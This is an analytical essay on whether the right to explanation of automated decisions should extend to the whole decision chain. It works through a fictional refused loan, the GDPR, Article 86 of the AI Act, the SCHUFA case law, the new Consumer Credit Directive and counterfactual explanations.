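# Requiring system-level causal explanations of automated decisions

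## What the right to explanation covers and what the proposal would add

A right to explanation is a legal right to learn how an automated process led to a decision about oneself. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) uses the term "automated decision-making" for any decision about a person's rights, interests or entitlements that relies on an automated process, whether the process makes the decision or only provides information to a human who does. *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* (Douglas, 2025) lists recruitment, healthcare triage, content moderation and predictive policing as typical uses, and includes welfare-fraud detection systems in Amsterdam and the United Kingdom among the failures.

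Two European Union laws contain the right to explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in certain high-risk decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) says this right will take practical effect on 2 December 2027.

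The AI Act also supplies most of the terms for the parties. A provider is the organisation that develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service. A deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, such as a bank using a bought-in scoring model. The affected person is the person the decision concerns, who asks the deployer for an explanation under Article 86. The GDPR uses a different term, controller, for an organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. One loan application can easily involve several controllers, each with its own suppliers.

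### A refused loan

A fictional lender uses a model that adds up points. The model starts with a score from a credit bureau, adds one point for every 100 euros of the applicant's monthly income, and subtracts 20 points if an outside fraud-detection vendor has raised a flag. The lender approves the loan if the sum is at least 60.

The applicant earns 2,500 euros a month, which is worth 25 points. The bureau reports a score of 30 and the vendor has raised a fraud flag, so the total is 30 + 25 − 20 = 35 and the lender refuses the loan. But the bureau has attached a stranger's debt to the applicant's file, and the correct score is 45. The vendor's flag is a mistake too.

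| What the lender receives | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong score, mistaken flag | 30 + 25 − 20 = 35 | Refused |
| Correct score, mistaken flag | 45 + 25 − 20 = 50 | Refused |
| Wrong score, no flag | 30 + 25 = 55 | Refused |
| Correct score, no flag | 45 + 25 = 70 | Approved |

An accurate explanation of the lender's model would tell the applicant that the sum was 35, which is 25 short, and that the flag subtracted 20 points. The lender might add that a monthly income of 5,000 euros would have been enough, since 30 + 50 − 20 = 60. This information is true but nearly useless, because the applicant's income was not the problem. The lender's model receives a number from the bureau and a yes or no from the vendor, so no explanation of that model can include the stranger's debt or the reason for the flag. The lender may not know about either.

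Asking the other two companies as well would not give the applicant the full explanation, even if both replied honestly. The bureau would find the stranger's debt, correct the score to 45, and work out that the lender would still have refused the loan at 50 points. The vendor would withdraw the flag and work out that the lender would still have refused at 55. Each company could then truthfully report that its own error did not change the outcome. The applicant would have three accurate explanations but still not know the most important fact, that the sum would have been 70 with correct records. To find that out, someone has to apply the lender's rule with both corrections made at the same time.

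The example deliberately uses a model that anyone can check with pencil and paper. Much of the debate about explanation concerns models too complex to read, for which, as Douglas points out, the available techniques give only approximations. The lender's formula needs no approximation, but the applicant still lacks an adequate explanation of the decision.

### Four objects of explanation

"Why did the lender refuse me?" can be a question about at least four different things.

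One is a model's output. In the example, this is the sum of 35 or, one step earlier, the bureau's score of 30. Most of the techniques called explainable AI explain this kind of output. They include feature attribution, which assigns each input a numerical share of the model's output.

The decision combines that output with the approval threshold and any discretion an employee had to depart from it. A lender with a threshold of 30 would have approved the same applicant on the same 35 points. Darapaneni and colleagues separate prediction, recommendation, decision and execution because different people are responsible for each. The model's owner is responsible for the accuracy of a prediction, while the person who adopted it is responsible for whether they used judgement or accepted it by reflex. These stages are not always separate in law. The EU's top court held in 2023 that a bureau's score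 can itself count as the decision if the lender relies on it decisively.

The decision procedure is what the lender applies to every applicant: which data it collects, why it considers them relevant, where it sets the threshold and when a human reviews the result. EU data protection guidelines lean towards explaining this procedure. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) recounts that, under the guidelines, an organisation should explain which categories of data it uses, why they are pertinent, how it builds a profile and how it uses the profile to decide. It need not disclose the model's inner workings. The applicant would learn from such an account that the lender buys in a score and a fraud check, which is more than the model's arithmetic alone would reveal. They would not learn whether the score and the check were right in their case.

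The decision chain is the widest of the four. It comprises all the systems, data sources and people that a decision passes through, from first input to final outcome, whichever organisation they belong to. In the example, it runs from the stranger's debt through the bureau's record matching and the vendor's fraud check to the lender's sum and refusal. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argues that such arrangements are now common. One company's sensor system may feed another's analytics system, which feeds a third company's decision-making system. The companies need not have agreed to work together towards the outcome, and each may understand little about those even one or two steps away, a limit the paper calls the accountability horizon.

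The lender can explain its own model, decision and procedure from its own files, but it needs records belonging to the bureau and the vendor to explain the decision chain.

### The dispute over whether the right exists

In Europe, lawyers first had to settle whether the GDPR gave people a right to explanation. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman asserted in 2016 that it did. In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that it did not, at least for specific decisions.

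Their argument starts from a distinction between explaining how a system functions in general and explaining a specific decision. They illustrate it with credit scoring. Before any decision, the company can describe the types of data it considers and the purpose of the score. Only afterwards can it also tell an applicant her own score, the data that counted in her case and the weight of each. With that distinction in hand, Wachter and colleagues went through the possible legal bases:

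- Article 22(3) lists the safeguards for automated decisions. They include human intervention, a chance to express one's view and a chance to contest the decision. An explanation is not on the list.
- Recital 71, in the preamble, does mention an explanation of the decision reached, but recitals only guide interpretation and do not bind. The European Parliament had proposed putting the explanation into the binding text, and the final negotiations left it out, which suggests a deliberate choice.
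- Articles 13 and 14 require information when an organisation collects data. At that point there is no decision yet, so the information can only concern the system in general.
- Article 15, the right of access, applies later, but on their reading it too extends only to the system's general functioning.

"Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the ..." argues that the GDPR provides only a limited "right to be informed". The paper concedes that future case law could establish a right to explanation by interpreting the safeguards in Article 22 more broadly.

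Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, published later the same year, thought this far too restrictive. Articles 13 to 15 provide for "meaningful information about the logic involved", which they considered a right to explanation whatever it is called. They proposed that, to be "meaningful", the information must at least enable the person to exercise her rights, for instance to contest the decision or to judge whether she has a claim for discrimination. They also argued against rigidly separating the system from the decision.

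In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union took a position closer to that of Selbst and Powles, recognising a right to an explanation of how a specific decision was made. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which of her personal data the controller used in the automated decision and how. The case began when an Austrian mobile operator relied on an outside firm's credit assessment to refuse a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month.

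So the main issue in the EU is now how far the right reaches, not whether it exists. The 2017 dispute was about whether people are entitled to an explanation of a particular decision or only of the system in general. Even someone who receives an explanation of a particular decision may learn only about one company's part in it. Selbst and Powles's functional test offers some support for requiring more. The loan applicant cannot effectively contest the refusal without learning about the stranger's debt and the mistaken flag, so an explanation that omits them arguably fails the test. But this extends their argument, and a court could equally hold that each controller need only explain its own part.

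### From one decision to the whole chain

The proposal can now be put in terms of two kinds of account.

An *individual decision explanation* is an account of why one person received one outcome, usually in terms of that person's own data. The lender's statement about 35 points and a threshold of 60 is an example.

A *system-level causal attribution* is an account of what each system, data source and human step contributed to an outcome, including steps run by other organisations. For the loan, it might read as follows. The bureau's matching error removed 15 points and the vendor's mistaken flag removed 20. The lender's rule combined them with the income points and required 60. Correcting both errors would have led to approval, but correcting only one would not.

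A system-level causal attribution can still be about one person's case, but it would trace the causes further back and cover more organisations.

The main argument for this second kind of account is that errors often arise outside the model. Cobbe, Lee and Singh make this point about an organisation's purposes in using a model and the assumptions behind its design, and it applies at least as strongly to bought-in data. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the standpoint of someone trying to overturn a decision. It lists the evidence such a person needs, including the input values the model used, limited access for trying out alternative inputs, and an opportunity to supply further information. This would help the loan applicant considerably, because she would see the bureau's 30 and could test the effect of a higher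 number, but she would still have to find out for herself why the number was 30.

A further argument concerns harms that no single company causes. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that a risk may come from the interaction of several suppliers' technologies and may appear only once the combined system is in use. It adds that a supplier may not know it has created a risk, or may withhold what it knows, probably to protect commercial confidentiality. In the loan example, either mistake alone would have brought the applicant below 60, so the refusal is not quite a harm of this kind. But with both present, neither the bureau nor the vendor could have reversed the refusal by correcting only its own error.

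The main objection to requiring system-level explanations is that nobody has settled what they should look like. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) ask whether the explanation of an output produced by several AI systems should combine the individual explanations or use only the last model's, and whether either would be accurate. They find few or no standards for designing explanations that cross organisational boundaries, and no standard mechanism for tracing or auditing across those boundaries. A downstream company can blame its supplier for a fault, and the supplier can blame how the company integrated its product.

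*AI Supply Chains* (2025) tests whether explanations of separate models can be combined to explain the output of a chain of models. It compares two explanations of the same output. One is produced with access to the entire chain. The other combines separate explanations of the upstream models using the chain rule from calculus, which multiplies the effect of an input on an intermediate result by the effect of that intermediate result on the final one. If the two explanations differ, information has been lost. The study also compares how much someone seeking a different outcome would have to change under each explanation.

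In the loan example, the stranger's debt lowers the bureau's score by 15 points, and each bureau point moves the lender's sum by one point, so this method correctly shows that the debt lowers the sum by 15 × 1 = 15. But the applicant is complaining about a refusal, and approval depends on a cutoff at 60 instead of varying smoothly with the sum, so the 15 points do not translate into any fixed share of the refusal. Even a perfect explanation of every model in the chain would still include the stranger's debt as a valid input. Discovering that the debt belongs to someone else requires checking the record against the facts.

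Other objections are largely non-technical. Third-party suppliers may refuse to cooperate. Cobbe, Lee and Singh cite an applicant in Australia who could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because a third party owned the system and intellectual property rights protected it. They also warn that too much information can make a process harder to understand, and that model explanations already put an undue burden on the people they are meant to help. A report covering five companies could easily make this worse.

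The question is whether a legal right can demand a system-level causal attribution, either instead of an explanation of the individual decision or in addition to it. Replacing the individual explanation could deprive people of the short answer that many of them want, and would serve anyone who really was refused because of their income less well. Adding a system-level attribution would keep the short answer, but someone would have to collect records from every organisation in the chain, and it is not obvious that every refused loan justifies the expense.

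## Establishing what European law already requires

The refused loan applicant already has the right to ask each of the three companies for the data it holds about her and, in some circumstances, for an explanation. How much of the decision chain an explanation must cover depends on a few phrases in the GDPR, the AI Act and a new directive on consumer credit, and on how courts have interpreted the GDPR since 2023.

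### The wording of the GDPR

Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing ...", where the decision has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. Profiling is the automated evaluation of personal aspects such as someone's finances or reliability. Article 22(2) permits such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if legislation authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented.

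Article 15(1)(h), part of the right of access, requires a controller to tell people who ask whether it makes decisions of this kind. "At least in those cases", the controller must also supply "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with "the significance and the envisaged consequences" of the processing.

The same article contains two simpler rights that matter for a decision chain, and a company can comply with both without explaining a model. A person can obtain her data and, if the controller got them from someone else, "any available information as to their source" under Article 15(1)(g). So the lender has to tell the applicant that the 30 came from the bureau and the flag from the vendor, and the bureau has to show her the file with the stranger's debt in it.

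Point (h) is harder to use when several companies are involved. It applies to decisions in which no human had a real part, and it binds the controller responsible for the decision. The bureau can reply that it only supplied a number, and the lender that it does not know how the bureau calculated it.

### When a score counts as the decision

An applicant known as OQ received much the same reply from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A lender had refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data behind the score and delete entries that OQ thought were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data protection authority of Hesse declined to act, so OQ sued the authority in the administrative court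 in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice as C-634/21.

The Court ruled on 7 December 2023 that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and it classed credit scoring as profiling. The remaining condition was a significant effect on the person. The Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. It held that this condition is met when the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

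The Court's reasoning bears directly on decision chains. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the bureau would not have to give an explanation under Article 15(1)(h), because it would not have decided anything. The lender would have to give one but generally could not, because it would not have the information. The Court avoided this gap by moving the duty to the bureau, which has the information.

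That helps with the bureau's model but little else. The bureau still doesn't have to describe the lender's threshold, the fraud flag or the weight of income, and it may know nothing about them. However, the judgment does not stop the lender's refusal from also being a decision. The fictional lender applies its formula without human involvement, so the lender and the bureau would each have to explain its own step.

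The ruling also affects whether the scoring is lawful. A score that counts as a decision falls under the general prohibition in Article 22 and needs one of the exceptions. *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das Scoring*, an analysis by the German think tank cep, therefore describes such scoring as permissible only within narrow limits. This gives a bureau a second reason to deny that its customers rely on the score.

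### What the explanation must contain

In C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court considered what the explanation must contain. The claimant was the customer whom the Austrian mobile operator had rejected. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the credit assessment firm to explain its logic, and a federal administrative court found that the firm had not done so adequately. The city authority responsible for enforcing that ruling refused to enforce it because it thought the firm had already supplied enough information. The customer challenged this refusal, and the administrative court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what explanation the firm owed.

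On 27 February 2025 the Court ruled that the firm had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the customer's data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile. Because the explanation must cover what was "actually" applied, a generic brochure about scoring is not enough. Neither the algorithm itself nor a description of every computational step satisfies the duty, because most people could not understand them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to give a counterfactual explanation, which would tell the customer the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result.

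The suggestion refers to the personal data "taken into account", which for the lender in the loan example include the bureau's score of 30, the vendor's flag and the applicant's income. The phrase doesn't restrict the lender to changing one item at a time, so a court could ask the lender for the sum with a score of 45 and no flag, which is 70. But the lender would need to know which values to try, and on the day of the refusal it has no reason to choose 45.

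Radtke notes in *Right to explanation* that, in the Austrian case, a high and possibly incorrect score had oddly led to a negative decision. If so, an explanation of the credit profile alone might have left the customer more puzzled. Someone would also have had to explain how the operator used the profile. The Court did not need to decide this question because the claim was against the assessment firm.

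The firm had also argued that the information was a trade secret. An Austrian statute excluded access, as a rule, if it would endanger a business secret of the controller or a third party. The Court held that a state cannot decide the outcome in advance by statute. A controller that relies on secrecy must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. Radtke explains that a national court may have to consider limited disclosure, such as showing the algorithm only to the judge.

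Third parties' secrets go through the same procedure, so a lender could not refuse to answer simply because its contract with a fraud vendor forbids disclosure. But the procedure works only for information the lender has. If the vendor sends only a yes or no and does not share its rules, the lender has no rules to submit to the judge.

### The German judgments of October 2026

German civil courts were slow to follow. Three weeks before the Federal Court of Justice ruled, Janal (2026) complained in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* that most of them were carrying on as before and defending their earlier case law with new arguments.

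That case law went back to a 2014 judgment of the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court. According to Blasek's (2025) slides for a legal conference, the judgment protected the score formula, the weighting of its elements and the way comparison groups were formed as trade secrets. Some lower courts had already moved away from it. In LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court in Bavaria read Article 15(1)(h) as covering which inputs had affected the score and how heavily each was weighted, and did not accept trade secrecy as a reason to withhold this information.

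On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided four SCHUFA cases (I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25). *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the full judgments that their legal reasoning is almost word for word the same. SCHUFA won every appeal. The court set aside the parts of the Higher Regional Court of Dresden's rulings that went against SCHUFA and sent the cases back there for a new hearing.

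In the first case, described in Pfitzer's *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (2026), SCHUFA wrote to a man in October 2023 with a table of the scores it had supplied to companies over the previous twelve months. For enquiries from the same bank, the probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and SCHUFA did not explain why in the letter. It rated groups of data, such as past payment problems or length of credit history, on a scale of plus and minus signs. It also gave him a "base score" of 20.22%, which it says it calculates only to inform the person and never sends to anyone else.

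The Dresden court had ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weighting of the criteria that affected the score most, and considered it irrelevant whether the score had harmed the man. The Federal Court of Justice disagreed. It held that calculating a score is a decision and is profiling, but that it significantly affects a person only if a third party relies decisively on the transmitted score in dealing with a contract. The Dresden court must now examine whether each score meets that condition. If nobody in fact receives the base score, the man has no right to an explanation of it.

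This would leave most claimants with an impossible task, since they have no access to the bank's decision-making. Several appeal courts had nevertheless put the full burden of proof on them. In OLG Nürnberg (2025), the Higher Regional Court of Nuremberg noted that the bureau had no access to the lender's decision-making either, and left the burden with the claimant. The Federal Court of Justice recognised the same difficulty but reached the opposite conclusion. It reasoned that none of the three parties involved has all the information, and that the right would be worthless if this defeated the claim. It therefore relied on the EU principle of effectiveness, which requires that rights derived from EU law be enforceable in practice.

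The claimant now has to show only that the bureau sent a score to a company and that the company or an affiliate made an adverse contractual decision soon afterwards. A court then presumes that the company relied decisively on the score, unless the bureau casts doubt on this. The lawyer Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, calls this the lightning-and-thunder rule. Pfitzer reports that banks' statutory duty to assess creditworthiness themselves does not rebut the presumption, because the duty does not show how much weight they give the score in practice.

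The presumption may also help by giving bureaus a reason to ask for evidence, in their contracts with lenders, of how the lender used the score. A bureau will need this evidence to rebut the presumption, and no statute makes lenders supply it. Bureaus may not bother, though, since giving the explanation may be cheaper.

The court found the 2023 letter inadequate where the score was decisive. SCHUFA would have to explain the criteria by which it rated each type of data, how it weighted the types against one another, and obvious puzzles such as the range of scores sent to one bank. The court rejected the general objection that this would reveal a trade secret, and followed the Court of Justice in requiring a balance of interests. It did not require SCHUFA to disclose the formula, and it did not accept that the GDPR entitles anyone to an account of a score's predictive value, meaning its scientific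 robustness.

These passages on what an explanation must contain are conditional. The court reversed because there was no finding of a significant effect and because two orders were vaguely worded, so it has described what SCHUFA would have to explain but has not yet ordered it to explain anything to anyone. Nicolas (2026) points out in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that the required level of detail remains open. SCHUFA has meanwhile introduced a new score with twelve published criteria, which is replacing the model at issue in the four cases.

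Hubrig objects that the right now arises only after someone has been refused a loan or a flat, which turns a means of democratic control into a tool for limiting damage. This criticism of the policy has force, but it matters less to the loan applicant, who has already been refused. The more serious limit for her is that the explanation covers only the bureau's part of the decision. It would show how heavily payment problems counted in her score, but not the 20 points that the lender took off for the fraud flag.

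The case does contain one hint that an explanation may have to extend across that boundary. LG Bayreuth recorded that SCHUFA adjusts its base score up or down according to the customer's industry and the type of transaction. In Blasek's example, one person's score was 9955 points for banks and 9988 for mail-order firms. The enquirer's identity is an input in such a system, so a bureau that has to explain why its scores differ will probably have to describe who asked and for what purpose.

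### Article 86, phrase by phrase

The AI Act places the duty to explain on the deployer. The wording below is from the consolidated text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk page, *Article 86*.

| Phrase in Article 86(1) | Consequence for the refused loan |
|---|---|
| "subject to a decision which is taken by the deployer" | The claim is against the company that uses the AI system. A lender that merely buys a score may reply that the bureau uses the system. |
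| "on the basis of the output" | A human may take part in the decision. The word "solely" is absent. |
| "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III" | Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, includes credit scoring. It expressly leaves out systems for detecting financial fraud. |
| "in a way that they consider to have an adverse impact" | The applicant's own view of the harm to her health, safety or fundamental rights counts. |
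| "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" | The lender must explain what the system did within a larger process. |
| "the main elements of the decision taken" | The lender must name the chief grounds, which arguably include the fraud flag. |

Because fraud detection is excluded, Article 86 would give the applicant no right to an explanation if the vendor's check were the only AI system involved. The lender's sum is probably not an AI system, because humans wrote all its rules. Her claim therefore depends on whether the bureau's model counts as AI. Blasek names logistic regression, a long-established statistical method, as a typical technique for such scores, but whether it counts as AI under the Act is disputed.

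Where the article applies, the phrase about the system's role is the most promising part for a system-level causal attribution, because a role exists only in relation to other parts. To describe the role of the bureau's score sensibly, the lender has to mention that it added income points, subtracted 20 for a flag from elsewhere and compared the sum with 60. Radtke suggests, in a single sentence that he does not develop, that the article could matter most through this phrase, and that information on how different AI systems interact might help people exercise rights under other laws, such as product liability. He cites Recital 171, under which the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights.

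A reluctant deployer could use the wording of Article 86 to argue for a narrow duty to explain. The article's title is "Right to explanation of individual decision-making", and its text refers to "the AI system" in the singular and never mentions suppliers, data sources or other deployers. The legislature was able to regulate relations between companies, since elsewhere in the Act it requires certain suppliers to assist providers of high-risk systems, but it gave deployers no matching power to obtain the explanations they need from others to answer an affected person.

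The singular is the weakest of these points, because a decision that uses two listed systems would give rise to two explanations, each describing a role in the same procedure. The missing power to obtain information is a more serious obstacle. A court can order the lender to explain how its own procedure combined the outputs, because the lender knows this. Ordering the lender to investigate why the bureau's number was 30 would require a very strained reading of the text. On the most defensible reading, Article 86 covers how the systems interact at the point of decision, but not what happened earlier in each one.

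Under Article 86(3), the right also applies only to the extent that EU law does not otherwise provide for it. Radtke argues that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, as the Court of Justice now interprets it, already requires most of an explanation of the procedure and the main elements of a decision, so Article 86 adds little beyond an explanation of the AI system's role. He also argues that the two provisions apply to much the same decisions.

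But Radtke's account seems to overlook the word "solely" in Article 22. If a loan officer reads the bureau's score, interviews the applicant and then refuses the loan without drawing strongly on the score, there is no automated decision under Article 22, so Article 15(1)(h) does not guarantee an explanation. Article 86 can still apply, because the officer decided on the basis of the system's output. Recital 171 suggests a narrower scope, because it refers to decisions based "mainly" on such output, but recitals are not binding. Mixed decisions like this are common when people are involved in the process, so Article 86 may matter more in these cases than Radtke's account suggests.

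A court in Sofia has asked the Court of Justice about Article 86 in C-806/24, *Yettel Bulgaria*, a dispute over charges that a telecoms company calculated automatically. It is a poor test case because the Court can resolve it without deciding what "role" means. Annex III does not list telecoms billing, and the dispute began before the article applied.

### Whether Article 86 applies yet

The original Article 113 made most of the AI Act, including Article 86, applicable from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The Commission's proposal applied the delay to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which cover the classification of systems, the technical requirements and the duties of providers and deployers. Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The AI Act Service Desk's consolidated text of 27 July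 2026 marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, and Article 86 is not marked.

Under that structure, the legislature postponed the duties related to the Article 86 right to an explanation, but not the right itself. An applicant could argue that she has been able to invoke the right since August 2026. A lender would answer that Article 86 covers only "high-risk" systems, and that Article 6(2), which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, was postponed, so no Annex III system is legally high-risk until that provision applies.

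The lender has the better argument, though no court has yet ruled on it. Article 86 refers to "high-risk" systems listed in Annex III, when it could have referred simply to systems listed there. Article 6 also removes some listed systems from the high-risk class, so the list alone does not determine which systems qualify. This reading agrees with the date Darapaneni and colleagues give for when the right takes practical effect.

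Even then, many existing systems may be exempt. Article 111(2) exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market at the cut-off date, unless their design changes significantly. A bureau that avoids such changes could keep an old model outside the Act for years.

### The new rule for consumer credit

Loan applicants get a more useful right sooner, under the new Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, which applies from 20 November 2026. Under Article 18(8), a consumer whose creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data" can demand human intervention from the creditor. This includes "a clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. The consumer can also state her view and ask the creditor to review both the assessment and the decision.

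This avoids several of the difficulties described so far. Automated processing only has to be involved, so neither the bureau nor the lender gains anything by pointing to a human or to the other company. The applicant brings the claim against the lender, whom they already know. The claim covers the whole creditworthiness assessment, including the part the lender bought from a bureau, so the lender cannot satisfy it by just referring the applicant to the bureau.

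It is less clear how far upstream the lender must go. The "logic" of the processing could mean the lender's formula alone or the bureau's model as well. If it includes the bureau's model, the lender has to obtain an explanation from the bureau, but Article 18(8) does not oblige the bureau to provide one. Whether the explanation must cover the fraud check is a separate question, because suspected fraud is not the same as inability to repay. The fictional lender subtracted the flag from the same sum, so it is hard to deny that the flag formed part of the assessment. A lender that ran the fraud check separately, before any scoring, would have a stronger case for leaving it out.

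Article 19 of the directive also requires a creditor that refuses credit after consulting a database to tell the consumer the result of the consultation, which database it consulted and which categories of data it took into account. This duty is modest, but it lets the applicant know which bureau to contact without having to make a separate request.

A directive binds member states and generally creates no duties for private companies until national law implements it. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) on the German bill is dated 15 April 2026, almost five months after the transposition deadline of 20 November 2025.

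Germany combined this reform with a new scoring provision, section 37a of its data protection act, which Hubrig says takes effect on the same day, 20 November 2026. Bitkom (2026), the association of Germany's digital industry, welcomed the aim of settling the law after the SCHUFA ruling but said the draft failed to achieve it. Bitkom objected in particular to an absolute ban on using address data. The four cases now back in Dresden concern old letters, but new applicants will also be able to rely on the newer rules.

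Article 18(8) provides a right to explanation under EU law, so Article 86(3) of the AI Act gives it priority over Article 86 where the two overlap. By the time Article 86 has practical effect, consumers who are refused loans may rarely need it. It will matter more in areas such as recruitment or public benefits, which have no equivalent of the credit rule.

### What a court could order in the loan example

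The applicant has a strong case against the lender. A court could order the lender to disclose the score, the flag and where each came from, and to explain how its formula combined them with her income. Article 15(1)(h) supports this because the formula refused her automatically, and Article 18(8) supports it independently once national law has implemented it. A court could probably also order the lender to state what the sum would have been with other values she specifies. It could not order the lender to explain the bureau's record matching, which the lender has never seen.

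The bureau has to show her its file, which would reveal the stranger's debt. She would not need to argue decisive reliance for that, because access to the data does not depend on Article 22. To get an explanation of the score as well, she would show that the bureau sent it and that the refusal followed soon afterwards. A German court would then apply the presumption. The bureau would struggle to rebut it, since the lender's formula adds the score for every applicant, and with a score of 55 she would have got the loan despite the flag.

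The vendor's duties are harder to determine than those of the other two. If it only processes data on the lender's instructions, it is not a controller, and she must direct her request to the lender. If it is a controller, it must give her the data behind the flag, subject to any exceptions in national law that protect fraud investigations. It would have to explain the flag's logic only if a court extended the SCHUFA ruling from credit scores to fraud flags. The ruling's reasoning fits, because a fraud flag is also an automated evaluation of a person that another company acts on.

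The vendor could deny that its flag was decisive, because the sum without it would have been only 55. That argument fails once the bureau's mistake is corrected, so whether the vendor owes an explanation could depend on whether the court knows about the mistake. The Court of Justice has not said whether "draws strongly" refers to a company's general practice or to the effect in the particular case. The Court relied on what banks do in almost all cases, which suggests it meant general practice. That reading would help the applicant if the lender always deducts 20 points for a flag.

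Article 16 of the GDPR also gives her the right to have inaccurate data corrected, and Article 19 normally requires the bureau and the vendor to pass corrections on to everyone who received the data. The lender would then hold a score of 45 and no flag, and when she asked for a review under the credit directive, the result would be 70.

Existing law can thus produce the right result, but slowly. The GDPR gives a controller one month to respond to a request, and up to two more if the request is complex. If the applicant asks the lender for its sources, then asks the bureau and the vendor for their data, and then demands corrections from both, three months can pass without any company missing a deadline. She also has to suspect both the bureau and the vendor. If she pursues only the bureau, she will get her correction, ask for a review and receive a second refusal at 50 points. No provision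 requires any of the three companies to discover that the two errors together caused the refusal.

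## Testing a counterfactual standard

European law requires explanations to be "meaningful" or "clear and comprehensible" but does not specify their form. A legislator who wanted a firmer rule could require a counterfactual explanation, which tells a person what different data would have changed the result. The Court of Justice has suggested that this might be enough. Counterfactual explanations are also easy to produce, which makes them the obvious first candidate for a legal minimum.

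*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) introduced the idea to the debate. Wachter and Mittelstadt had also co-written the paper arguing that the GDPR gives no right to explanation. The 2017 paper proposed that companies go beyond the GDPR's limits and give counterfactual explanations to anyone who asked, whether the decision was favourable or unfavourable and whether or not a human had taken part. In the paper's example, a lender refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year and adds that an income of £45,000 would have secured it.

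"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" proposes that an explanation should help the person understand the decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what she could change to get a different result in future. The paper argues that none of these aims requires explaining how the model works internally. Such an explanation would be hard to follow, since a modern network can have more than ten million parameters and human working memory holds about seven items. A counterfactual covers only the link between a few facts and the result, so the organization using the model can keep most of it secret.

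### How the method finds the smallest change

The model stays fixed while a search procedure alters the person's data, looking for the smallest alteration that brings the output to the desired value. Wachter and colleagues write the task like this:

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- x is the person's actual data. For the loan applicant these are an income of 2,500 euros, a bureau score of 30 and a fraud flag.
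- x′ is the altered data that the procedure is trying out.
- f(x′) is the model's output for the altered data.
- y′ is the output the person needs, which is 60 in the loan example.
- d(x, x′) is the distance between the actual and the altered data.
- λ (lambda) is a weight that sets how heavily a missed target counts against a large change.

The first term grows when the output misses the target, and the second grows when the data change a lot. For a given λ, the procedure finds the x′ with the lowest total. It then raises λ and repeats the search until the output is close enough to the target.

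The distance needs some care, because euros and score points are different units. The suggested formula is:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

For each feature k, the formula divides the size of the change by MADₖ, the feature's median absolute deviation. For income, this is the median of the gaps between each applicant's income and the median income. Five applicants who earn 1,500, 2,000, 2,500, 3,500 and 9,000 euros have a median income of 2,500. The gaps are 1,000, 500, 0, 1,000 and 6,500, and their median is 1,000. The one very high earner hardly affects the result, which is why Wachter and colleagues prefer this measure to the standard deviation. Because the formula adds up plain differences instead of squaring them, it also tends to concentrate the change in one or two features, which keeps the explanation short.

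Suppose that, among the fictional lender's applicants, the median absolute deviation is 1,000 euros for income and 5 points for the bureau score, and that the search does not change the fraud flag. An extra point from income adds 0.1 to the distance and an extra point from the bureau score adds 0.2, so the search raises only the income. With λ at 0.01, it stops at 4,500 euros and a sum of 55, which is still a refusal, because closing the remaining gap would add more to the distance than it would take off the penalty for missing the target. With λ at 1, it reaches 4,995 euros and a sum of 59.95. Higher values of λ bring the answer as close to 5,000 euros as the lender likes.

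### A test on law students' grades

Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a dataset of law students. They trained a small neural network to predict first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. Even this network had 941 weights. A predicted score of 0 meant average, and for each of five students the search had to find data that would have produced a 0.

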